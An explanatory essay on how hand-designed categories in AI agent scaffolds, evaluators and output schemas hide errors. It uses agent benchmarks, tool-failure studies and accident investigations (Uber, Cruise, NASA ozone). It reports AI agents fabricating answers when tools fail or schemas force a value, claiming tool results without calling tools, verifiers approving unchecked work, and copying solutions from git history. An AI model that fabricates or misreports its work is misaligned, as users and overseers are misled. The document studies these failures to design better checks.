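# How hand-designed categories in AI agent scaffolds limit which errors can be noticed

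## How the categories in a record decide which errors can be seen

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. Its scaffold, which many papers call a "harness", is the code, prompts, memory, tools and roles that developers place around the model. The scaffold records each run in categories that a designer chose beforehand, and those categories limit which errors anyone can later notice. An event that the categories cannot describe may pass as normal, even when the raw evidence shows that something went wrong.

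AERA, an agent presented in *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026), is a small example. It plays ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal. A game can end in a win or a game over, and a faulty step can return an empty value with no game state. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026), a paper on another agent for the same games, reports that AERA's released evaluator handles all three results through the same termination path, and the agent records each one as solved. The paper therefore does not compare AERA's completion counts with official ones.

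Liew's own paper describes a similar fault in a different program. If a player sends a click without coordinates, the game engine crashes, and the software library around it catches the crash and returns a win. Liew obtained such "crash-wins" on 18 of the 25 public games and reports that none of AERA's scored runs relied on them. Both accounts may be right. The entry "solved" looks the same in every case, so someone would have to check the raw return values to settle the matter.

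### An agent and its record

Suppose a simpler agent has one tool, a commercial people-search service, and a user asks it how many vice presidents work at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The model writes a call with two parameters, seniority and company size. The service returns rows, and the agent answers. The agent's trace is the full sequence of steps, calls and results.

A schema is a fixed description of which fields a record has and which values each field may take. The schema for this tool might define seniority as free text or as an enum, a closed list of values such as "vp" and "c_suite". The schema might also include an escape value, such as "insufficient evidence", for cases that no ordinary value fits.

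A monitor is a person, program or model that reads traces or outputs and flags problems. It may work from a failure taxonomy (a fixed list of failure types) or a rubric (a list of grading criteria). Larger scaffolds divide the work into roles, each with its own instructions and access to information. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes two checkers of a written document that can detect different errors because they receive different information. One sees the draft and its sources, so it can detect fabricated claims. The other sees the draft and the assignment, and judges whether the argument holds together.

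*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, points out that a run combines the model's reasoning, the scaffold, the environment, the tool interfaces and the evaluator, and that a failure may begin in any of them. A record with only a field for the final result doesn't show where the failure began.

### The encoding argument

Let x be a raw event, meaning everything that actually happened, and let e be the encoding that turns it into a record e(x). Let g be a check that reads only the record and returns a verdict. Now take two events x and y with the same record:

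e(x) = e(y), therefore g(e(x)) = g(e(y)).

When two events have the same record, any check that uses only the record gives them the same verdict, whether the check is a one-line rule, a human expert or the most capable model available. If the check involves chance, as a language model's answer often does, both events have the same probability of each verdict. The record has a blind spot when one of the two events is good and the other is bad. A perfect check exists exactly when no good event shares a record with a bad one.

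*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent a people-search service a series of nearly identical calls. With "vp" and a correctly written size range, the service returned 28,417 results. With "vice_president" it returned zero, because it did not recognize that term. With the range written as "51-200" where the service expected a comma, it ignored the range and returned 160,884. Every call returned the standard HTTP success code. In a fourth possible case, the service understands the query but nobody matches. Suppose the scaffold records these four outcomes in a field with two values.

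| What happened | Sound answer to the question? | Recorded value |
|---|---|---|
| Query understood, people found | yes | rows |
| Size range ignored, too many people found | no | rows |
| Query understood, nobody matches | yes | no rows |
| Job title not understood | no | no rows |

A check on this field must treat all "rows" results alike and all "no rows" results alike, so only four checks are possible. Passing everything misses both errors. Flagging "no rows" catches the misunderstood title but raises a false alarm on the correct empty result and misses the ignored range. Flagging "rows" catches the ignored range but raises a false alarm on the correct rows and misses the misunderstood title. Flagging everything catches both errors but raises two false alarms. Each check therefore gets two of the four outcomes wrong. The number of false alarms and missed errors in practice depends on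 how common each outcome is. If 95 of every 100 empty results are correct, a rule that flags them all raises 95 false alarms to catch five errors.

A richer record does help. Li and colleagues repeated the call without the size range and again received 160,884 results. Since the count did not change, the filter probably had no effect, an error that cannot be seen from a single response. In the argument's terms, e must cover everything the check can consult, and a second call enlarges e.

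Lehmann and colleagues prove a related result about whole histories of play. They call two histories distinguishable if some sequence of further legal actions would lead to different observations, costs or outcomes. They call an encoding sufficient if the encoded history, together with the future actions, determines what follows. A sufficient encoding must give distinguishable histories different codes, because two histories with the same code would turn out the same under every continuation. If a game has a hidden switch, for example, two screens can look identical even though the next move will have different effects. Lehmann and colleagues therefore label each screen in their own record by its part in the game, for instance as one the agent acted on, a frame of animation or the end of a level.

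A designer can safely merge events in a record if the difference between them won't affect any verdict or later decision, but it is hard to know in advance which differences will matter.

A verdict returned to the agent is also a record, so the same argument applies to it. In the experiments in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents told only that verification had failed repaired a third to a half of their misses in one round. Naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rounds of reporting only that something was wrong. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) reaches the same design for agents that act in the physical world. Its evaluator returns evidence and a reason along with the status, because an agent given only a status can retry but has no information about what to change.

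### Four ways to lose an error

AERA's evaluator gives two different outcomes the same value, a fault that is also common on the command line. When a program finishes, it returns a number called its exit status, and by convention 0 means success. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 156 commands that normally ask a question before acting, with the input closed so that no answer could arrive. Eighteen of them (11.5%) returned 0 without carrying out the requested action. For example, "rm -i", which asks for confirmation before deleting files, returned 0 but left the files in place. The agent therefore receives the same number whether the action was done or skipped. When the researchers kept the input open and told the agent what the program was waiting for, false claims of success across five models fell from 34 to 9.

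Adding values to a field may not be enough. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench, removes infrastructure failures, roughly 27% of trials, and then separates passes, completed wrong answers and timeouts. These categories are far more careful than AERA's single path, but they overlap. Graders also scored the state that timed-out agents left behind, and 11.8% of the graded timeouts passed. How a run ended and whether it succeeded should therefore be recorded in separate fields.

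**An error can go unnoticed when a record has no field for it.** In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 biological databases and tools through the programming interfaces and wrapper code that agents use to reach them. They confirmed 91 cases in which a call appeared to succeed but information went missing without notice, a count they offer as an illustration and not as a rate for such tools in general. The most frequent type of issue was missing data or fields, with 38 occurrences. Typically, an interface returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent reports them as "the records". None of the returned values is false, but the response has no field to show that it is incomplete, so a check on the existing fields will find nothing wrong.

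**A field forces a value that the evidence does not support.** Li and colleagues found this in a car-listing service whose documentation described vehicle condition as "used or new". When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent "used" in 23 of 23 calls, although the service also accepted a separate code for certified cars. The service returned plausible cars of the wrong kind. The researchers' own comparison test could not detect the error because the filter had an effect, so only someone who knew the original request could see the mismatch. The same problem occurs when an agent reports its findings. In *PhantomFill* (2026), required fields left a model no field for declining to answer.

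**No role has the job of checking.** Sometimes the record contains evidence of an error, but nobody acts on it. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a shopping agent noted that a merchant's promise to restock in 18 days contradicted a warehouse list showing units available, but it abandoned the purchase anyway. The teams in that study verified information only where the protocol forced them to. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) traces the gap to the programs that coordinate agents. These programs ensure that an agent followed the protocol and reached a declared end state, and people then take the end state as proof that the output is correct. Benchmarks have a similar problem. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) argues that a benchmark's reward function goes untested because it defines success.

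Adding a checking role doesn't guarantee that errors will be noticed. *TeamBench* (2026) examined 384 cases in which a verifier agent accepted bad work. Some verifiers approved the work without inspecting the evidence, and others repeated the worker's claim that the task was complete.

The distinction matters for repair because a new value, a new field, an escape value and a new duty are different changes to a scaffold. Replacing the monitor with a stronger model makes none of the first three changes.

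### Surprise and failure

Records and monitors often put surprises and failures in one category. A surprise is an event that contradicts a prediction, and a failure is an event that someone judges to be bad by some standard. Detecting a surprise therefore requires a prediction, while detecting a failure requires a standard. Either can occur without the other.

An event can be both a surprise and a success, as when a move wins a level though the agent expected it to do nothing. A less clear case occurred in AERA's runs on the game FT09, where an error message appeared immediately before the entry "SOLVED". Liew first logged the message as a bug and returned to it only when repeated runs showed the same timing. The message was unexpected, but it did not by itself show that anything bad had happened, and the cause of the win is still unconfirmed.

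It is easy to construct a case in which an agent fails without surprise, such as one where it correctly predicts that its next move will lose the game. In practice, the more troubling cases are those in which the agent had no definite expectation. Li and colleagues followed 94 runs in which a query returned zero rows because the service did not recognise a term. The model tried another value in 11 of these runs, never successfully, and in 41% of the 94 it told the user that no such people or records existed. An empty result can be a surprise only if the agent has some idea of how many results to expect.

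Whether a scaffold registers a surprise also depends on what the record holds, because it compares the prediction with the record and not with the event itself. Tycho's scaffold verified its world models, which are programs that predict how a game will respond, by comparing their predictions with stored screens. In many cases it stored the wrong screen at the end of a level. In one configuration, the check passed against an incorrect screen in 3,030 decisions about whether to repair a model. Lehmann and colleagues could re-evaluate 1,565 of those decisions, and in every one the correct screen would have triggered a repair. Official scores did not depend on the stored screens, which may be one reason the error went unnoticed.

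### What a type or a prediction makes visible

Categories can also make errors detectable, so having fewer is not always better. A check needs some definition of which records count as wrong, and categories are one way to provide it. For example, if a form has a single free-text box, "14 March" in place of a price breaks no rule, but a very simple program can reject it once the designer declares the field to be an amount of money. A prediction can serve the same purpose, since an agent that expects about 30,000 results has a reason to question getting zero.

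The evidence for this effect is at least as strong as the evidence for blind spots, and some of it comes from the same study. Li and colleagues sent deliberately altered values to live services from 27 vendors. Where the schema stated a constraint in machine-checkable form, all 111 calls returned an explicit error. Where the constraint appeared only in a sentence of documentation, 44 of 61 calls failed silently. For one parameter, which the documentation explained only with an example, the models failed on all 88 attempts. After the accepted terms were put into a closed list, they failed on none of 89. Li and colleagues are affiliated with Monid, the intermediary through which they reached the vendors, and its validator raised 110 of the 111 errors. That still fits the explanation, because a validator can enforce only what the schema states. The validator's messages also named the offending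 parameter and listed the legal values, whereas the vendors' own rejections read only "Invalid input".

AERA also benefits from a closed list, since its schema allows only seven actions. When Liew ran the same small model with free-form reasoning, it produced an eighth action that didn't exist in 10 of 25 games, which never happened with AERA. The free-form agent still finished eight games to AERA's three or four, but it also had more room to explore. The comparison is therefore evidence that AERA makes fewer invalid moves, but not much evidence about overall performance.

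An incomplete list can cause some errors while preventing others. In the car-listing case, the short list "used or new" kept the models from inventing terms but led them to weaken their requests and ask for the wrong cars. When Li and colleagues put the full vocabulary into the schema, weakened requests fell from 23 of 179 calls to 0 of 176.

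## Tracing a missed error to the category that hid it

After a scaffold misses an error, its designer has to decide whether to add a field or have someone watch more attentively. The right repair depends on whether the screen showed nothing unusual or the person watching it was distracted. The designer can usually find out which in four steps.

1. Recover the raw event from whatever survives outside the suspect record, such as sensor logs, video, unprocessed return values or witnesses.
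2. List every record that people or programs made of the event, in order, and note who or what acted on each one.
3. Find the first record in which the event looks the same as another situation that needed a different response. Write down both situations.
4. Ask whether a different category at that point would have changed the outcome. If possible, run the event again through the altered system.

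The third step applies the encoding argument to a real event. If two situations produce the same record, the agent will respond to both in the same way. In the people-search example, the investigator would stop at the service's reply, because it didn't show whether the service had applied or ignored the size range. The fourth step is needed because a defective category may not affect the result.

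### Could a competent reader have noticed?

A sceptic might object that any missed error can be blamed on a missing category in hindsight, so the explanation gives a designer no guidance. If a night guard falls asleep and a burglar gets in, for example, someone can always say that the logbook needed a column for whether the guard was awake.

The claim that a category hid the error therefore needs a test it can fail. The test is whether a fully attentive expert with plenty of time, who has only the record in question and doesn't know how things turned out, could have noticed that something was wrong. If the expert could have, as when the guard's camera feed showed the burglar, the categories are not to blame.

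| Could the reader have noticed? | Likely fault | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, but nobody was looking | Inattention | Duties, staffing, alerts |
| Yes, but an automatic check drew its line in the wrong place | Bad threshold | The cut-off, or the response tied to it |
| Not from this record, though an earlier one held the difference | Category fault, or a wrong choice among adequate categories | The field, value or rule that lost the difference |
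| Not from any record | Sensor fault | What the system measures |

The third row covers two faults. A list may lack a suitable value, which adding one would fix, or a program may pick the wrong value from an adequate list, which needs a different repair.

Hindsight can still bias judgments about what the imagined reader would notice, because anyone who knows the outcome tends to see warnings everywhere. Investigators can guard against this by mixing the record with records of ordinary runs and showing them to people who don't know the outcome. They also have to state exactly what the reader may see. For example, a reader with the full trace can tell whether an agent solved a task or copied the solution from the repository's git history, but a reader with only the benchmark score can't.

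The best-documented cases come from fields outside language modeling, where official investigators or the original teams preserved the raw data. In all three cases below, the categories only partly explain why the error was missed.

### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an experimental self-driving car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the driving system into a Volvo SUV, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat to oversee it. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph.

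The software gave each detected object one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or other. It predicted the object's path from the typical goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. But whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Recorded class | Predicted path |
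|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

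By 5.2 seconds before impact, a person walking towards the car's lane had the same record as an unknown object standing still in another lane. The car should slow down for the person but can drive past the object. Even a competent reader could not have distinguished them using only the current class, position and prediction, but the whole series of positions would have shown the difference. The sensors had captured that series, since investigators later used the car's own sensor data to plot the woman's path across the road. This part of the miss is a category fault because the rule about class changes discarded the earlier positions.

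A second gap was that the software's list of goals for a pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk did not include crossing the road. The software could still predict such a crossing from the person's observed speed and direction, but only while it classified the person as a pedestrian, which it never did in this case. The NTSB attributes that failure to the absence of a crosswalk in one passage, but in its later analysis treats it as part of a general difficulty in identifying objects. If the second explanation is right, the software also made a classification error that no change to the list of goals would have prevented.

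The evidence suggests that the missing goal could have been noticed without hindsight, because Uber's staff already had the category that the company's software lacked. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained its operators for that situation.

The final 1.2 seconds involve a different kind of fault. By then the software still had the wrong class, but it had correctly predicted a collision. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software's maximum permitted braking (0.71 g) could no longer prevent the crash. In that situation it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard just to soften the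 impact. These were choices about thresholds and responses, and better categories at that stage would have changed little.

The operator's inattention mattered too, and the NTSB named it as the probable cause. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and the inward-facing camera shows the operator looking down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. An attentive operator, who could see the road without relying on the software's classes, would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The woman appears on the dashboard video only two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that a person could see considerably further than the video showed.

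After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed and let it assign pedestrians the goal of crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay. In a simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it, which prevented the collision. This is good evidence that the old design mattered, although Uber ran the simulation itself. Uber had also changed several things at once, so the result can't isolate the effect of any single category.

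Volvo ran a separate simulation of the car's factory emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and tested 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. A second system that detected hazards in its own way might therefore have prevented the death even if Uber had not changed its categories. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's system on, put a second person in each car, added a camera system that alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away, and limited its tests to 25 mph.

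### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her at about 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. It then drove forward and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. These figures come from a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator along with a longer investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

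Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains why the car moved. After a collision, one part of the software chose between staying put and pulling over out of traffic, based on who else was involved, how severe the crash seemed and where the impact had occurred, such as the front or the side. In this case the software recorded a side collision and ordered the car to pull over.

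The same record covered both a person under the front of the car, who needed it to stay still, and a collision at its side, after which pulling over may be sensible. Anyone who knew only that a side collision had occurred and that the car had not yet reached an acceptable stopping place would also have pulled over. Yet raw footage from a wide-angle camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them.

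The list of impact locations already included the front, so this error had a different cause from the similar-looking one in Tempe. The software chose the wrong location because its estimate of the pedestrian's position was inaccurate. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), an independent reconstruction based on the same reports, points to a sensor problem behind that estimate, since the car's body partly blocked its laser sensors' view of the area just in front of it. The software also failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over is supposed to end, because the map had a mislabelled lane edge.

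The object classes did not cause the later movement either, even though the software had classified the pedestrian only intermittently. Exponent found that this made no difference, because the software treated everything other than a vehicle like a pedestrian when choosing its response to a collision. The cautious choice to merge those classes did no harm in this case.

There is a stronger case that a category fault kept the car from taking account of the woman after it lost track of her. It had tracked her until after the Nissan hit her. Koopman argues that the software made no allowance for a pedestrian who disappears just after being hit, and that the car should not have moved without a remote operator's approval. A field for "person nearby, now lost" would have distinguished this stop from an ordinary one. This diagnosis is plausible but hard to confirm, because Cruise redacted much of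 Exponent's analysis before publishing it, including details of how the software chose its response.

A much less specific category did help. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, and one wheel began to spin. The mismatch in wheel speeds put the car into a degraded state that made it stop. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The general check for abnormal motion ended the manoeuvre early even though the software had not identified the cause of the mismatch.

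Inattention explains little about the dragging itself, because remote staff had no time to act. By Koopman's timeline, the car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. The record they had was enough for a person to notice the problem, and one of them later described seeing and hearing the bumps.

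The same procedure also helps explain the company's response that night. Staff first worked from a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. At 12:16 a.m. the communications team drafted a statement saying that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian. The video would have looked the same whether the car stayed stopped or drove on, so even a careful viewer could have made the mistake. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer who had examined technical data from the remote assistance centre told colleagues about the dragging.

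Cruise's leaders already knew about the dragging when they met regulators later that day. According to the investigation Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, they played or tried to play a full 45-second video and did not mention the dragging aloud. Connection problems probably kept viewers in three of the meetings from seeing the video clearly. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish an intent to mislead, but it did not interview the regulators.

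The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Two days later Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet, and in November it recalled the software on 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise stated that the updated software would have kept the car stationary. This answers the fourth step of the procedure, but it is the company's own judgment. Cruise described the repair only as an update to the collision detection subsystem, so outsiders can't tell whether engineers added a category or improved how the software chooses among existing ones.

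### The ozone readings that software flagged

The third case is often cited as an example of software hiding a discovery. In the popular version, NASA's satellites measured the ozone hole over Antarctica, but a computer program threw out the low readings as errors, and NASA found them only after British scientists published their own measurements in May 1985. Pukelsheim (1990) set out to check this story in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*.

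Richard McPeters, who led NASA's ozone processing team, told Pukelsheim that this was a myth and traced it to a mistaken answer a colleague gave on television. The software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units (the standard unit for total ozone above a point) as possibly wrong, but never deleted them. McPeters considered this threshold reasonable because nobody had reported a reliable measurement that low before 1983.

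The limit also had a technical basis. The satellite measured ultraviolet light rather than ozone, so the software had to infer the amount of ozone by comparing the readings with a set of standard vertical profiles. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the set contained 21 profiles, with totals from 200 to 650 units. The software could not reliably process readings far outside that range.

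The flag covered both faulty measurements and real ozone loss, so no reader could tell from the flag alone which one lay behind a single reading. But the team could look for a pattern across many readings. When it processed the data for October 1983, the number of low-ozone flags jumped, while values outside the polar region remained normal. A competent reader of the whole data set could notice the problem, and Bhartia and McPeters report that several did. By their account, the team found the anomaly within hours and analysed it within days.

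Delays and faulty ground data kept NASA from announcing the discovery first. The team was about nine months behind, so it did not process the October 1983 data until the middle of 1984. It then compared the satellite values with the only ground station data it had, from the South Pole, where the instrument showed a normal 300 units. Those readings were wrong because someone had taken them at the wrong wavelengths. The British station at Halley Bay had correct readings but did not send them to the international archive. Correct South Pole data arrived in October 1984 and confirmed the satellite values. In December the team submitted a summary for a conference the following August, and the British paper appeared between the submission and the conference.

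Communication failed as well. A member of the British group wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm the low values, but the letter went to a different NASA centre, and there is no record that anyone there passed it to the ozone team. In *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017) concludes that isolated research groups and poor communication explain the delay better than excessive trust in an algorithm.

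Joseph Farman, who led the British work, gave a different account in an oral history that a reader quoted beneath Schmidt's article. He said the software had been flagging something like 70% of the October data and nobody was looking. If so, the main fault was inattention. The conference summary is strong evidence that NASA's team knew about the low values before the British paper came out. But the claim that the team noticed them within hours rests on the recollections of its members, who had an interest in correcting an embarrassing story.

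On either account, the flag worked as an escape value, since it marked readings that the ordinary categories could not handle and kept them available. The accounts differ on how soon someone counted the flags. Once the team took the readings seriously, it repaired the categories by extending the profiles for 200 and 250 units downwards to create approximate profiles for lower amounts. The new profiles had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere, but the resulting maps of the ozone hole closely resemble those NASA later produced with correct profiles.

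## Designing the fields an agent must fill in

NASA's software could flag an ozone reading that its standard profiles did not cover, but an agent filling in a form often has no such option. If the field for a customer's mood accepts only moods, the agent has nowhere to record that nobody transcribed the call. It must either break the format or make up a mood. Models differ in which they do, but a designer can avoid both outcomes by changing the schema.

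### From requested formats to enforced ones

Agents usually exchange data in JSON, a text format of named fields and their values. In the simplest setup, a developer pastes a schema into the prompt and asks for JSON that matches it. The model may return matching JSON, leave out a field, or write a sentence explaining why it can't answer. A program then checks the output and rejects anything that doesn't match the schema.

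Vendors have since begun enforcing schemas during generation. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains that the new feature guarantees output that follows a particular schema, while the company's earlier "JSON mode" only made valid JSON more likely. Anthropic's developer guide *Structured outputs* describes the same guarantee, achieved through constrained decoding.

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the schema and rescales the rest. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as a formula. If P(s) is the model's ordinary probability for token s, and Z is the total probability of all the tokens that the schema permits at that point, the new probability is:

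P_C(s) = P(s) / Z if the schema permits s, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a mood field accepts only "frustrated", "neutral" and "satisfied", and the model has no transcript. Without that restriction, it might put 90% of its probability on "unknown" and 6%, 3% and 1% on the three moods. The decoder blocks "unknown" and rescales the moods to 60%, 30% and 10%. The record will then most likely contain "frustrated", and it won't show that the model had put 90% on "unknown". The model can't refuse in prose either, because a JSON object has to begin with a brace and the decoder blocks any other first token.

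OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, lists two situations in which the output may not match the schema: the model refuses for safety reasons, or it runs out of tokens. The guide doesn't list lack of evidence. The software can also make fields compulsory without the designer intending it. The programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI's feature allowed no optional fields at launch, and Anthropic's Java library marks every field as required even if the developer sets "required" to false.

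A required field must appear, but it need not force the agent to invent an answer, because its permitted values can include null or "insufficient evidence". With these tools, the designer has to include such a value to let the agent decline to answer.

### The same question in prose and in a form

*PhantomFill*, which the independent researcher Rana Muhammad Usman published in July 2026, tests what models do when they lack the information to fill in a form. Usman created 40 social-media posts with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but no reply text, so any claim about what people said in the replies was invented. Thirteen models answered the same question about each post in three formats: a few sentences of prose, a schema in which every field accepted an escape value, and a schema with required fields and no escape value.

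| Model | Fabricated in prose | With an escape value | Required, no escape value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B (open-weight) | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight other open-weight models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 gives the clearest result. It detected the lack of data in the first two formats but invented an answer every time in the third, so an inability to detect the gap can't explain the invented answers.

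The other rows fit less well with Usman's claim that the form itself causes hallucination. Most of the open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) already invented reactions in prose, so the form could not make them much worse. Their main problem was that they rarely used the escape value, although Gemma 4 26B did so in 40% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 became more honest under the strict schema because it refused to fill in the form.

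To address the possibility that these models were only following a request for JSON, Usman reran five open-weight models with constrained decoding and made the escape value one of the permitted options. They fabricated in every trial. In about 200 trials, they used the escape value 12 times for the level of controversy and never for the sentiment, the themes or the sample reaction. Usman concludes that the models notice the option and avoid it wherever using it would mean giving up an answer. But all 12 uses came from two of the five models. The other three never used the option, so they may have overlooked it.

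The type of field also affected how often the model invented an answer. In a second test, 20 support tickets had detailed metadata but no transcript of the customer's call. GPT-5.5 invented a value for customer sentiment, a closed-list field, in all 20 trials, often inferring frustration from the ticket's priority and the number of earlier contacts. It invented a customer quote in none of the 20, because that field was free text and the model could write "no quote available". It invented complaints in 3 of 20, where the field required a list with a minimum length.

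Adding an instruction to the prompt often failed to prevent fabrication. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to state when no reaction data existed. When the fields were required, four of the six, including GPT-5.5, fabricated as before. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it filled the form with nulls, and Claude Opus 4.8 rarely fabricated with or without the instruction.

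*Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (Lin, 2026) provides more direct evidence that models take instructions from a schema. Lin put correct category definitions in the prompt and wrong ones in the schema's field descriptions. Accuracy fell from 52.5% to 7.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 100% to 73.3% for GPT-5.5, but by only 2.9 points for GPT-4.1. Designers should therefore keep the definitions in the prompt and schema consistent when they change either.

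Models that refused to invent an answer usually broke the format. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote prose in all 40 social-media trials, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 39 of 53. On the support tickets, Opus returned valid JSON in a structure it made up, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. A program could read that refusal if its developer had planned for it. In the social-media test, only GPT-5.5 with an escape value avoided both invented answers and broken formats.

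PhantomFill has a single author and small samples, with 40 trials for most social-media results, 20 for tickets and 10 per model for the instruction test. Even ten fabrications in ten trials are compatible with a true rate of about 72%. A language model judged the prose answers while code scored the forms, so the two rates are not perfectly comparable. Usman did not run any closed model with constrained decoding. Anthropic's guide now lists newer versions of all three Claude models tested.

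### Forms that ask for too many items

The closest follow-up, *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026), tests eight newer open-weight models but no closed ones. The models had to list all items of some kind in each of 558 real documents, such as emails and receipts. The schema sometimes required more entries than there were true items. In one example, an email contained a single request and the schema required three. The model returned the request, an explanatory sentence and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

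With no minimum number of entries, 34.5% of the lists had too many, which is ordinary extraction error. Stating a minimum in the prompt raised the share to 55.4%, and enforcing the minimum through the decoder raised it to 90.1%. Allowing "N/A" under the enforced minimum lowered the share to 51.0%.

The escape value worked better when a document contained no true items and the schema required just one entry. Models then listed something false in 82.4% of enforced runs without "N/A" and 30.0% with it, slightly below the 34.9% with no minimum. This conflicts with PhantomFill's finding that open-weight models ignore escape values, though the models, tasks and wording differed. Barali and Paudel also told the models in the prompt to use "N/A" when information was missing, which may have helped.

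Qwen3.5-9B padded 81–83% of its lists with thinking mode on, up from 43–47% with it off, even though its reasoning usually included a statement that the document had too few items.

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Model in Controllable Generation*, saw similar pressure in a diffusion language model, which fills in many parts of a text at once. Giving the model a template of empty slots raised the share of fields with unsupported content from about 40% to 47%. Instructing it to write null in unused slots lowered the share to 34%.

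### Why a valid invention is worse than a crash

When Claude Haiku 4.5 answers a form in prose, the program reading it fails and an engineer sees an error. But if GPT-5.5 enters "frustrated" for a call that nobody transcribed, the record looks the same as one for a customer who really was frustrated. By the encoding argument, no check that reads only this record can tell the two apart. A case study from JSON Schema, the project behind the schema standard, describes constrained generation as "making invalid outputs impossible rather than merely detectable". This clearly helps with missing brackets, but when evidence is missing, it also removes the error that would have alerted the engineer.

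Records that fit the schema often contain wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly all models produced valid JSON, but the best model got 83.0% of values right for text, 67.2% for images and 23.7% for audio.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) found the same pattern one step earlier, in the data that tools return to an agent. Four agents attempted 30 multi-step tasks, with a tool set to fail in 2,100 runs. When the tool returned plausible but incomplete data, the agents fabricated an answer in 38.3% of runs. When it denied them permission outright, they fabricated an answer in 15.3% and reported the failure in 78.1%. One agent read half of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

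A tool call also has fields that an agent must fill in, and checking that each argument has the right type will not catch a wrong value. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) changed one argument in an agent's first tool call to another valid one, such as replacing London with Manchester. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Where the altered call ran without an error message, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. When three language models judged the same answers, the measured increase was only 2.5 points, mainly because the models had task descriptions to compare the answers with, not the correct values.

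Gurram also found agents that reported tool results without having called a tool, in 0% to 42.5% of runs depending on the model. The scaffold was largely responsible, because its parser looked for a final answer first. If a model wrote a tool call and an answer in the same response, the run ended before the call was made. This happened in 462 of the 469 closed-model runs in which no tool was called. Most of the models were old, but the fix applies to any model. The scaffold should run the call first, and only the scaffold should be able to write to the field for a tool's result.

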